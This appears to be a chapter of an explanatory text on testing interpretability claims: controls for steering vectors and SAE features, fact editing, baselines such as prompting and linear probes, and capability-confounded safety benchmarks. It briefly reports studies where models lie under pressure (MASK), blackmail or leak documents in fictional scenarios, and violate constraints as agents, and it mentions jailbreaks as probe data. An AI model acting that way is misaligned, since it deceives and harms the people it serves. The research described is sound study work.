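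That range includes weak responses, because a feature counted if its activation rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations under the most effective of several ways of inserting words. Even with the conventional threshold for a large effect, 0.8, a handful of words activated 23 to 66% of features in the 14 configurations that the paper reports most fully.

Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the features that had not responded. They asked a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to guess what each feature detected and to write two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that activated the feature strongly, and paraphrases of real reasoning that barely activated it. It had up to ten rounds. None of the 248 features passed this test, and Gemini classified 236 of them as false leads with high confidence. Many responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

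This test may be too hard, because an opponent with ten attempts might find counterexamples to almost any single feature, even one that contributes to reasoning along with many others. Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning may be spread over many features, or mixed with verbal cues inside one. Their result counts against the simple claim that a particular feature *is* the model's representation of reasoning.

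Two of the configurations used the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained, on the same layer of the same model, and differed only in their collection of reasoning text. Inserted words activated 77% of the candidates in one and 59% in the other. Ma and colleagues examined 40 of the other candidates, and counterexamples ruled out all of them. But Ma and colleagues chose their candidates by a different method, so the 46 features from the earlier paper may not be among them.

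Ma and colleagues also steered one model with each of its top three features. Accuracy on GPQA fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%, and accuracy on AIME fell for two features and stayed the same for the third. The abstract calls these changes minimal, although the largest was a fall of 24 points. Ma and colleagues don't treat the falls as evidence against the features, and they would not have treated a rise as evidence for them, because earlier work had shown that making a model write "wait" and continue can raise scores on such benchmarks. A feature that only detects "wait" would pass the usual selection test, and amplifying it would make the model write "wait" more often, which might raise accuracy even though the feature doesn't represent any reasoning.

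### One word that accounts for most of a gain

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found a real case of this kind. They trained their vectors with reinforcement learning on maths problems instead of deriving them from contrasting texts. They started with a vector of zeros at one layer, froze the rest of the model, and adjusted the vector until the model gave more right answers. The result is close to the best that a single added vector can do at that layer.

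On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a steering vector at the last layer raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 14.3% to 29.4%. Retraining the whole model raised it to 43.8%, so the vector produced about half of that gain. The gain alone doesn't show that the vector represents reasoning.

A vector added at the last layer can affect only the choice of the next token, because no later layers process it. Sinii and colleagues multiplied this vector by the matrix that turns final activations into scores for each token, and "To" scored highest. They then ran 1,000 problems with and without the vector and measured how the probability of every token changed at each position. The probability of "To" increased the most, mainly at the first word of the answer. When they added "To" to the end of each prompt instead of using the vector, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, roughly three quarters of the vector's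 gain.

It is less clear why "To" helps so much. Perhaps an answer that opens with "To solve this" tends to continue with orderly working. The base model's score was also sensitive to how it chose tokens. Without any vector, the score rose from 14.3% to 24.8% when the model always chose its most probable next token instead of sampling at random.

The finding held for a vector trained on a different set of problems. In a Llama model, the last-layer vector closed less of the gap and favoured "Step". Starting each answer with "Step" helped that model too, and helped more than the vector did when the model always chose its most probable token. This makes sense because the vector keeps steering the model after the first word, when steering is no longer useful.

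A vector at the second-to-last layer of the Qwen model reached about 37%. When Sinii and colleagues made it bypass attention in the final layer, more than half of its gain remained, so it worked mainly through the other half of the layer, which processes each token separately. Like the last-layer vector, it promoted "To", but it also promoted line breaks, the symbols that begin a comment in computer code, and words such as "calculations" over "solution". Vectors in the middle of the model did better, at up to about 40%, and changed the final activations in a very different direction from the last-layer vector. Nobody yet knows how they work. The "To" result therefore explains the gain at one layer and leaves open whether vectors elsewhere affect something more like reasoning.

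Fang and colleagues argue that their strategy features do more than promote keywords, because directly raising the probability of the keywords worked much less well. But in their main experiments, they trained the SAEs on the last layer. A vector added there shifts the probability of every word in the vocabulary, while their comparison raised only a few. The vector can also influence the reasoning only through the words the model writes. Steering with these features is still a way to control the model, but its success isn't evidence of a deeper concept inside it.

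### What a noise control establishes

A random control shows that a vector's direction matters, but not why. The last-layer vector made Qwen begin its answers with "To", which a random vector almost certainly would not have done. It would therefore have beaten any number of random vectors, even though the label "reasoning direction" was wrong.

Ward and colleagues compared their backtracking vector with five alternatives: random noise, the model's average activation, a scaled-up copy of each activation, and vectors for two other kinds of sentence, deductions and descriptions of the problem. They counted how often the model wrote "wait" or a similar word. The backtracking vector had a much larger effect than any alternative, so not every such change to the activations makes the model backtrack. The vectors for other sentences are the most informative alternatives, because they were computed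 from the same text by the same procedure and differ only in the sentence label.

However, noise also made the model write "Wait" more often, and the text stayed coherent and seemed to include more backtracking. This matters for experiments on the same model that compare steering only with no steering, as Galichin and colleagues did. If noise alone makes the model reconsider its work, some of the effect of any "reflection feature" may come from the disturbance rather than the feature.

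Ward and colleagues also checked whether their vector simply pushed the model towards a particular word, which turned out to be the explanation in the Qwen case. When they converted their layer-10 vector directly into token scores, it did not point towards "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did, but they were worse at causing backtracking. So the layer-10 vector isn't simply a push towards a word. It may not represent backtracking either. In unsteered text, the direction was present almost everywhere and didn't closely match the places where the model backtracked. They had also computed the vector from the activations of the ordinary model, which doesn't backtrack however strongly one steers it. They suggest that the vector represents some more general concept that the reasoning model has learned to use.

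Ward and colleagues use the word "wait" as a sign of backtracking, but it becomes less reliable as steering gets stronger. GPT-4o classified 63% of the sentences containing "wait" as backtracking without steering, but only 48% at the two highest strengths. Ward and colleagues, judging by eye, put the figure at about 83%. Some of the added "waits" may not reflect actual backtracking. The paper doesn't claim that the answers became more accurate, or report whether they did.

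The best control changes only the property that the researchers say is responsible for the gain. Zhuang and colleagues claimed that most places where a keyword suggests reflection are accidents. They restarted the model ten times from each of 541 such places, and at 93% of them it failed to reflect again in at least eight of the ten runs. They built a vector from the 36 reliable places and compared it with five vectors, each built from 36 places chosen at random. Under the 1,024-token limit, the model scored 18.2% without steering, an average of 42.5% with the random vectors, and 49.6% with the reliable one. The reliability of the places therefore accounts for about 7 of the 31 points gained, or 23%. This share may be an overestimate, because Zhuang and colleagues chose the cut-off for "reliable" on the same test questions, while the random vectors had no such advantage.

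### Editing a fact where it is stored

Editing changes a model permanently by altering its parameters. The best-known methods change one fact at a time, such as making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They grew out of an interpretability technique called *causal tracing*. A researcher scrambles the representation of "Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answers "Paris", then restores the original activations at one layer. If "Paris" comes back, that layer carries the fact. Tracing pointed to the model's middle layers. Editing those layers worked, and many people took this as confirmation that the facts were there.

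Peter Hase and colleagues tested this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). For each of many facts, they measured how strongly tracing pointed to a layer, edited the fact in that layer, and recorded whether the edit succeeded. The tracing results and edit success were almost unrelated. Edits worked better in some layers than in others, but the best layers were much the same for every fact, wherever tracing had placed it. The researchers also tried several other versions of the editing task. Even in the version most favourable to tracing, its results explained only a few per cent more of the variation in edit success than the choice of layer alone.

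This doesn't mean that causal tracing is wrong. Layers pass information forward, so an edit can override a fact before or after the point where the model would normally retrieve it. A successful edit shows where a change is effective, but it doesn't prove where information flows in the unedited model, which is what tracing is meant to find.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch strengthened the case against treating a successful edit as proof of where a behavior is located in a model. They returned to the attention heads that *Inference-Time Intervention* had selected for truthfulness, and searched for the best possible edit to any given set of heads. Editing randomly chosen heads in this way could work as well as retraining the whole model. The original gain on TruthfulQA therefore gives little reason to think that truthfulness is located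 in the selected heads.

Phillip Guo and colleagues gave a more favourable reply in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), arguing that the outcome depends on how researchers locate a fact and what counts as success. They compared techniques for finding components that affect the output with an analysis of where the model looks up facts about a subject. Edits to the lookup components held up better when the question was asked in a different form, and were harder to undo by further training. Hase and colleagues had mostly measured immediate success, which can hide such differences. An edit made where a model really stores a fact should last and generalise, not just work once.

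Information can also be readable from a model's activations even when steering with it doesn't improve performance. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a tiny 3-million-parameter model on a number puzzle where they could calculate at every step whether a solution was still possible. Simple classifiers could read from the model's activations whether an attempt would succeed. By the end of an attempt, the classifiers ranked a successful attempt above a failed one about 94% of the time. Nwadike and colleagues then steered the model with directions from these classifiers, from differences of means, and from direct optimisation for correct answers. None consistently improved its reasoning. The result may not carry over to large models, but in this model the information was clearly present, and a test based on steering gains would have missed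 it.

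## Comparing with methods that use no interpretability

A control can show that an explanation caused a gain, but not whether the same gain was possible without the explanation. To find out, researchers compare the method with a *baseline*, a competing method for the same task that uses no interpretability.

Suppose highlighted words raise the film-review model's accuracy from 80% to 84%, while random words leave it at 80%. Then the content of the explanation caused the gain. But if a plain instruction to watch for sarcasm also gives 84%, someone who only wants accurate labels has no reason to compute attributions. Conversely, highlighting might beat every plain instruction even though random words work as well as the ones chosen by attribution.

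### What the competing methods may use

The outcome of a comparison depends on its rules. Samuel Marks distinguishes three ways to demonstrate an insight on a downstream task:

- A *fair fight* gives every method the same resources. If an interpretability method makes a model more honest using its activations and some examples of honesty, researchers should also try telling the model to be honest, putting the examples in its prompt, and retraining it on them.
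- A *no holds barred* contest lets competitors do whatever works, including collecting data that the fair fight ruled out.
- A demonstration *in the wild* requires the method to win on a problem that arises in practice.

Marks mainly asks for fair comparisons, and accepts toy problems. He thinks these comparisons provide most of the evidence that an insight is real. The more demanding comparisons also depend on whether the obstacle that hinders ordinary methods will ever occur outside the laboratory. He thinks conceptual arguments about future problems can partly answer that question.

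The weakness of a fair fight is that a method's inventors usually set the rules. They can restrict the data until few competing methods remain, and they may overlook one that the rules allow. Marks therefore says a method should beat the best baseline that exists, not just the best one its inventors know of.

The methods being compared may also receive unequal effort. *Pando*, a 2026 benchmark for interpretability methods, criticises an earlier benchmark, AuditBench, for this. In AuditBench, an automated auditor that could only question the model had a large budget, while the SAE tool supplied results on a fixed set of 50 prompts. Such a comparison may help someone choose between the tools in their current form, but it is a poor test of the ideas behind them.

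### SHIFT and the deleted words

Marks's own work shows how easily researchers can overlook a good baseline. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced SHIFT, a method for stopping a classifier from relying on a misleading cue. They tested it on the task of telling professors from nurses in Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the labels as well as profession did. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

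An ordinary classifier trained on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, mostly learned gender. On the test data, its answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time. SHIFT corrects this in four steps:

1. The researchers attach SAEs to the model and use gradients to estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training data. This gave 67 features.
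2. A person looks at the text on which each feature is most active, and at the words it promotes, and judges whether it is relevant to the task. They judged 55 features irrelevant, including one that promotes words associated with women.
3. They set those features to zero.
4. They can then retrain the classifier on the same biased data, to recover any accuracy lost along with the features.

To check the human judgements, the researchers used the balanced data to find the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Removing those features gave 88.5% accuracy on profession, the same as removing the features that people had picked without that data.

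Most methods for removing a misleading cue need some examples that separate it from the label, such as biographies of male nurses, but the rules didn't allow any. SHIFT beat the only reasonable baseline Marks could think of under these rules, a *concept bottleneck*, which classifies each biography using only how closely it matches a list of concepts.

A later blog post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, reports a simpler baseline of deleting the pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and then training an ordinary classifier.

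| Method | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Gendered words deleted, layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Gendered words deleted, layer 4 | 86.5% | Not reported |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

The two best methods that use only the biased data are practically tied. However, SHIFT used activations from layer 4, where deleting words did worse than SHIFT with retraining, and the post switched to layer 1 without explaining why. If that layer was chosen by looking at the balanced test data, the choice relied on information that the rules excluded. But the post also reports a classifier trained directly on another model's word embeddings, the numbers the model looks up for each word before any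 layer processes them. With gendered words deleted, this classifier reached 92.7%, so the task seems to need little more than knowing which words a biography contains.

The post also examined which of the 55 features mattered. Ten of them came from an SAE on the embeddings, so they could only track individual words. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% on the worst group, while removing the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. So most of SHIFT's benefit could come from features that amount to a list of gendered words.

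Marks accepted the criticism, concluding that SHIFT worked as intended but did not outperform the alternatives. Its success was not guaranteed, because enough information about gender might have survived for the retrained classifier to learn it again. Deleting words would fail where the misleading cue doesn't depend on particular words, which could be a reason to prefer SHIFT. Marks doubts this defence, because SHIFT will fail in the same cases if it is only an elaborate way of deleting words.

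One advantage of SHIFT is that it might expose a cue nobody had noticed, while someone who deletes gendered words must already suspect gender. Marks treats this as a minor point and isn't sure that interpretability is useful for discovering such cues. He is interested in removing a known cue without data that isolate it. If any approach were allowed, he expects SHIFT would do worse than collecting or generating biographies of male nurses.

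### Steering against prompting

AxBench (2025), a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compared ways of making a model include a chosen concept in its answers. The concepts came from automatically written labels for SAE features, so every concept had a feature meant to represent it. The competing methods included prompting, where another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and LoRA, a low-compute form of retraining that adjusts a small set of added parameters.

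A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the user's instruction and on including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. In one example from a later study, a user asks a model steered with a feature for alcohol how to say "good evening" in French. The model answers "Bonsoir" and adds a warning about excessive drinking. With ratings of 1 for fluency and 2 for each of the others, this answer scores 1.5 overall. A fluent answer that didn't mention alcohol would have scored 0, as would an essay about alcohol that didn't translate the phrase.

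Prompting worked best for making a model mention a topic. Averaged over two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, it scored about 0.89, compared with 0.62 for LoRA, 0.24 for difference-of-means steering vectors and 0.17 for SAE features. SAEs also did badly in a separate test of detecting whether a text contains a concept.

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen argued in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench had treated SAEs unfairly. A feature with the wrong label will score badly even if it steers well towards something else. They relabelled features using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity picked out the posts with that tag. They dropped rare tags and any features that had little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches. They also chose a separate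 steering strength for each feature from 20 options, and tested each choice on answers they had not used to make it. By their account, AxBench had used one strength for all features.

With these changes, features from several forums scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA result, but prompting still scored higher. The paper's full title states that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", which is true of some baselines but not of prompting, the simplest one.

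The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks. AxBench fixed the concepts first and asked each method to produce them, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched for the features that best matched some tag and tested those. That shows what an SAE does at its best, but a user who needs a particular concept may not find a good feature for it. They also took the LoRA score from AxBench instead of training LoRA on the new concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts, perhaps because the labels were simpler, so LoRA might have too. Their method also requires labelled data, which removes one of the main attractions of SAEs, and they could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with it.

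Steering with SAE features came close to prompting when rated only on including the concept, so the selected features usually did cause the model to write about the topics on their labels. Prompting still led in the overall score, which also depends on fluency and following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model. A method can score below prompting because its interventions are crude, even when its labels are right.

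### Features that predict an output without controlling it

Researchers usually find a feature for steering by checking when it is active. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (October 2026), Guo, Li and Chen ask whether this can work even in principle. They conclude that a feature's activity on ordinary text generally doesn't determine what changing the feature will do.

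A small example shows why. Suppose two activations always have the same value on ordinary text, but the model uses only the second. Both predict the output perfectly. Changing the first does nothing, and no amount of ordinary text would reveal this, because the two never differ there. A researcher who can see inside the model can get the missing information from gradients. For an intervention that adds a change Δ to the activations *h*, the expected effect on an output F is approximately

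effect ≈ average of Δ(*h*) · ∇F(*h*)

The gradient ∇F(*h*) measures how sensitive the output is to each activation. The approximation is good for small changes and gets worse as they grow.

Guo, Li and Chen tested this on four models with eleven tasks, such as completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". For that sentence, removing the feature that one standard selection method ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability from 34.9% to 40.3%. Across the tasks, they removed single features and checked whether the output moved in the predicted direction. Predictions based on gradients were right in 91 to 97% of cases, and predictions based on the feature's ordinary association with the output were right in 17 to 35%.

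The second range is below what coin flips would achieve, largely because predictions of no change counted as wrong. The association was measured only at the last position in the prompt, so it could predict nothing for the many features that were active only at earlier positions. A better-designed association would probably do better. Still, on new prompts, feature sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation for every combination of model and task.

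This may be one reason SAEs did badly on AxBench, where features were labelled according to the text that activated them. But when Jørgensen and Hansen left out their check on each feature's effect, their results got only slightly worse. Perhaps features that match a topic very closely also tend to control it, or perhaps steering a whole answer towards a topic is easier than changing the probability of one word. The October study doesn't change the ranking on AxBench, because it includes no comparison with prompting or retraining, and a larger effect need not be a more useful one. It does mean that steering can do badly because the wrong features were chosen. SHIFT had already used gradients to choose its features.

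### Detecting harmful requests

The other main comparison is on detection tasks. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. An ordinary linear probe gives a weight to every activation, while a sparse SAE probe uses only a few SAE features. If the features are the concepts the model uses, a sparse probe might be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

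Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 datasets. They focused on difficult conditions where they expected SAEs to help: few examples, very uneven classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes won on some datasets, but any method will win on a few when there are that many. The researchers therefore tested whether SAE probes improved overall results when added to a set of standard methods, and found that they did not do so consistently. In their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they call the findings "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

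Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more detailed case in 2025. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful. The training data mixed ordinary requests with harmful ones, some of them disguised with jailbreaks, which are pieces of text meant to defeat a model's safeguards. They also added decoys, such as a request to count the words in a harmful sentence. The final test used different sources, jailbreaks and decoys from the training data.

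The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one. The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the final test. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. An SAE probe with about 20 features fit the training data and did well on new requests of the same kinds, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the final test. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

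The comparison favoured the linear probe in one respect. While preparing the data, the researchers noticed that one of the best SAE features for separating the two classes responded to question marks. The harmful examples were all instructions, so only harmless ones contained questions. The researchers removed this and other differences in format before training either kind of probe. Without the SAEs, the linear probe would presumably have learned these shortcuts and done worse on the final test. But finding such faults may not require an SAE either, because Kantamneni and colleagues found similar ones by looking at the texts that an ordinary probe scored highest.

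But Smith and colleagues also cite a study by Trenton Bricken and colleagues in which SAE probes had a slight advantage at detecting misuse related to biology. The advantage came from taking each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Smith and colleagues suspect that a better probe without SAEs could do as well.

### What losing to a baseline implies

Each of these losses is a reason not to use the method for that task. An engineer who needs to detect harmful requests should use the linear probe, which is more accurate and takes less compute. But a loss is evidence that the SAE's account of the model is wrong only if a correct account would have outperformed the probe.

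Smith and colleagues list several possible reasons for their result. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them, and either would be a fault in the explanation. But a perfect SAE might also have lost. It would have features for misleading patterns as well as relevant ones, and nothing would make a sparse probe prefer the relevant ones. Harmful intent might also be a mixture of many concepts. Suppose it were the sum of 200 independent and equally important concepts, each with a perfect feature. A probe limited to 20 of them would have a correlation with harmful intent of only

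√(20/200) ≈ 0.32

The linear probe has no such limit. On familiar data, the sparse probe could compensate by using shortcuts, such as the style of particular jailbreaks, which would then fail on new jailbreaks. This explanation fits the observed pattern, but the experiment doesn't show whether it is correct.

Marks went further and argued that such experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs decompose a model well. He thinks that hypothesis could be false even if the SAE were flawless. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that they would have been content with SAE probes that came close to the linear probe, but that a large gap suggests the SAE had not found the right concepts. Smith and colleagues say they are now less sure that even an ideal SAE should outperform a linear probe.

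Marks has the stronger argument about the sparse probes, but the DeepMind team also ran a test that bears more directly on the SAE. An SAE's features add up to an approximate copy of the original activations. An ordinary linear probe trained on this copy scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the final test than one trained on the originals. This probe was not limited to a few features, so the difference suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. The result shows that the SAE's account is incomplete, but not that its features are mislabeled.

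In *principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks restricts the word "interpretability" to techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation. An ordinary probe that sorts requests doesn't qualify, so it can serve as a baseline. An SAE probe doesn't qualify either if a computer picks the 20 features and nobody reads them. Marks thinks the test is fairer when people read the features and decide which ones a classifier may use, as they did in SHIFT.

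Repeated losses to baselines are stronger evidence against SAEs than a single loss. Smith and colleagues don't regard any single failure as strong evidence, because nobody knows yet which tasks suit SAEs. But they argue that if SAEs were a great advance, it would be easier to find compelling cases where they beat baselines. The lack of such cases, along with failures elsewhere and known defects in SAEs, led the team to give SAE research lower priority. Marks draws a broader lesson from many of the same results. When an ordinary method wins, he lowers both his opinion of SAEs and his estimate of how often interpretability of any kind is needed.

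By late 2026, SAE steering had improved on its first AxBench scores but still trailed prompting, and the linear probe still had the better result in DeepMind's work on harmful requests. SHIFT had tied with deleting words, but on a task that turned out to be too easy to show a difference between the two methods. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* reports that later studies of similar methods on harder datasets had promising results. However, its authors knew of none that tried to separate concepts that matter for safety, such as flattering a user and being correct, where there is no short list of words to delete.

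## Separating safety gains from capability gains

Suppose researchers steer a model and its score on a truthfulness benchmark rises. Random vectors don't raise the score, and no prompt raises it as much. The method works, but the model may not be any safer. The benchmark might ask whether astronauts on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China. A model that knows more will answer more of these questions correctly, even if it is just as willing to lie. Anything that adds knowledge, including a larger model or more training data, can raise the score.

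Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the word *safetywashing* for presenting a capability improvement as progress on safety, whether or not anyone means to mislead. One of their examples is BBQ, a test of social bias. Some of its questions come with a text that leaves the answer open, so a biased model will fall back on a stereotype. Others come with a text that gives the answer, so the model mainly has to read carefully. The BBQ paper clearly presented the second kind as a contrast to the first, but Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind still used the second kind as a safety metric.

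### A capability score for each model

To find out how many safety benchmarks have this problem, they compared 26 chat models in four steps.

1. They made a table with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.
2. They standardised each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't dominate.
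3. They computed the *first principal component*, the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. Each model's weighted sum is its capability score.
4. They turned every safety benchmark so that higher means safer, and computed the rank correlation between its scores and the capability scores.

Five invented models show how this works.

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capability score | Truthful answers | Jailbreaks resisted |
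|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | −1.6 | 30% | 70% |
| B | 50% | 10% | −1.4 | 35% | 40% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 0.0 | 33% | 80% |
| D | 70% | 50% | 0.8 | 50% | 60% |
| E | 80% | 80% | 2.2 | 60% | 50% |

Model E is 1.41 standard deviations above the mean on knowledge and 1.63 above on maths. When there are only two benchmarks and they are positively correlated, the first principal component gives them equal weight, 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, so E's score is 0.71 × (1.41 + 1.63) ≈ 2.2. With more benchmarks, those that correlate most strongly with the others get larger weights.

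If *d* is the difference between a model's rank on capability and its rank on a safety benchmark, and *n* is the number of models, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

On truthful answers, only B and C change places, so Σ*d*² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On jailbreaks, Σ*d*² = 24 and ρ = −0.2. The company that made model E could advertise it as the most truthful of the five without having done any work on truthfulness. (Five models are far too few for a real study. If the two rankings had nothing to do with each other, a correlation of 0.9 or more would still turn up one time in 24.)

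### What the correlations were in 2024

Ren and colleagues write correlations as percentages, so 78.7% means 0.787. They call any correlation below 40% low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
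| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists them | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated closely with capability, including scores on TruthfulQA, the benchmark used for the best-known steering results on truthfulness. Correlations with training compute were similar, at 79.8% for MT-Bench and 83.1% for TruthfulQA.

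Comparing these figures with the 67.5% makes them look a little worse than they are, because the 67.5% measures correlation between single benchmarks, while the table's figures measure correlation between a benchmark and a combined score, which is less noisy. The first component captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models, which implies that a typical capability benchmark correlates with it at about √0.708 ≈ 0.84. MT-Bench and TruthfulQA fall slightly short of that, so they behave almost like ordinary capability benchmarks. The 40% cutoff is also rough, because with 26 models an observed correlation of 40% is compatible with a true one anywhere from about zero to nearly 70%.

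The negative correlations carry the opposite risk. WMDP consists of questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking, and a model scores well by failing to answer them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that by this kind of standard GPT-5 may be worse than GPT-2, which could not design a weapon. A method could therefore improve a model's WMDP score just by making the model less knowledgeable overall.

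### Newer models and benchmarks

Some of the same researchers later built a benchmark that tries to measure honesty separately from knowledge (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025, *The MASK Benchmark*). It tests a model on the same fact in two ways. A neutral question shows what the model believes, and a second prompt gives it a reason to say something else, such as a request to write a misleading press statement. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, whether or not the belief is true. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with the accuracy of the models' beliefs (87.3%) and negatively with their honesty (−59.9%).

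Part of the second result may come from the scoring. MASK doesn't count a response as a lie when the model evades the question or has no consistent belief to contradict. Smaller models had consistent beliefs less often, so fewer of their responses could count as lies.

Correlations can also change from one generation of models to the next. Ren and colleagues note that larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA because they had picked up more popular misconceptions, but that the trend reversed as models grew even larger.

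Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, measured capability with two knowledge benchmarks and compared it with behaviour in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak documents. Among 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, more capable models tended to avoid this misconduct less often, with a correlation of −0.44. When the researchers added newer models, for a total of 40, the correlation shrank to −0.16. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks rose from +0.08 to +0.34. The uncertainty intervals for both changes include zero, so neither establishes a trend. Models with similar capability scores also differed in safety depending on which company made them.

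They also found that correlations across only a few models can be misleading. Two of their safety measures had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18. The correlation between safety and capability also depends on which score is used. R-Judge asks a model whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Average accuracy on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on the MMLU exam questions. The share of harmless records that the model correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU scores. AgentHarm, which asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks, counts an agent that tries and fails as safe, so a less capable agent can appear safer.

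Comparisons between each model and its predecessor are also mixed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested old and new models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. Misconduct became less common in five families and more common in four, including Grok, where it rose by 22.8 percentage points.

### What one intervention did to one model

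These correlations don't show what a particular method did, because the models being compared differ in many ways at once. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that accompanied the 2024 paper, objected that capable models tend to be recent and may have received more safety training, which would produce a correlation even if capability had no effect. A co-author of the paper agreed that the correlations aren't causal and might not persist in later models, but defended them as a practical starting point for finding problems that scale won't solve.

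In the invented table, the share of truthful answers had a correlation of 0.9 with capability. But if a steering vector raised model C's share from 33% to 50% without changing its knowledge or maths scores, greater capability could not explain the gain.

Calibration provides a real example. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right. A common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. If *c* is the model's confidence and *p*(*c*) is the share of answers at that confidence that are right, it has two parts:

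Brier score = average of (*p*(*c*) − *c*)² + average of *p*(*c*)(1 − *p*(*c*))

Only the first part measures calibration. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. But the first scores 0.24 and the second 0.09, because the second is right more often. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based on the first part alone. Ren and colleagues accept, however, that the Brier score may work well for comparing calibration techniques on a single model.

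The direct check is therefore to measure both the target property and general ability in one model, before and after the intervention. Ren and colleagues doubt that a norm of reporting both is enough for the field, because researchers have ignored similar norms once a benchmark became popular. They prefer benchmarks designed to separate safety from capability. Their worry is fair for leaderboards, but a paper that steers one model can easily report both measurements.

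### A steering result that reports both

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) derives an honesty direction from 50 scenarios in which a model either admits a mistake or hides it, and applies it to Llama-3.3-70B in three ways. The first adds the same vector at every token. The other two change a token's activations only if they are not already on the honest side of a boundary. One of these moves the activations to a fixed target on the honest side, and the other reflects them across the boundary, so activations close to it move only a little.

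| Method | Honesty on MASK | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.6% | 82.2% |
| Same vector everywhere | 77.1% | about 69% |
| Fixed target | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| Reflection | 75.5% | 78.9% |

General ability fell in all three cases, so the higher honesty scores did not come from capability gains. The fixed target scores 5.7 points higher than reflection on honesty but 13.1 points lower on MMLU, which makes reflection the better choice for most purposes. If a paper reported only honesty, the fixed target would look like the better choice.

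The loss also weakens the evidence about honesty. A damaged model may evade more questions or contradict itself more often about what it believes, and MASK's usual scoring doesn't count either as a lie. This is a serious possibility for a method that lowers MMLU scores by 16 points, but much less so for reflection, which lowers them by about three.

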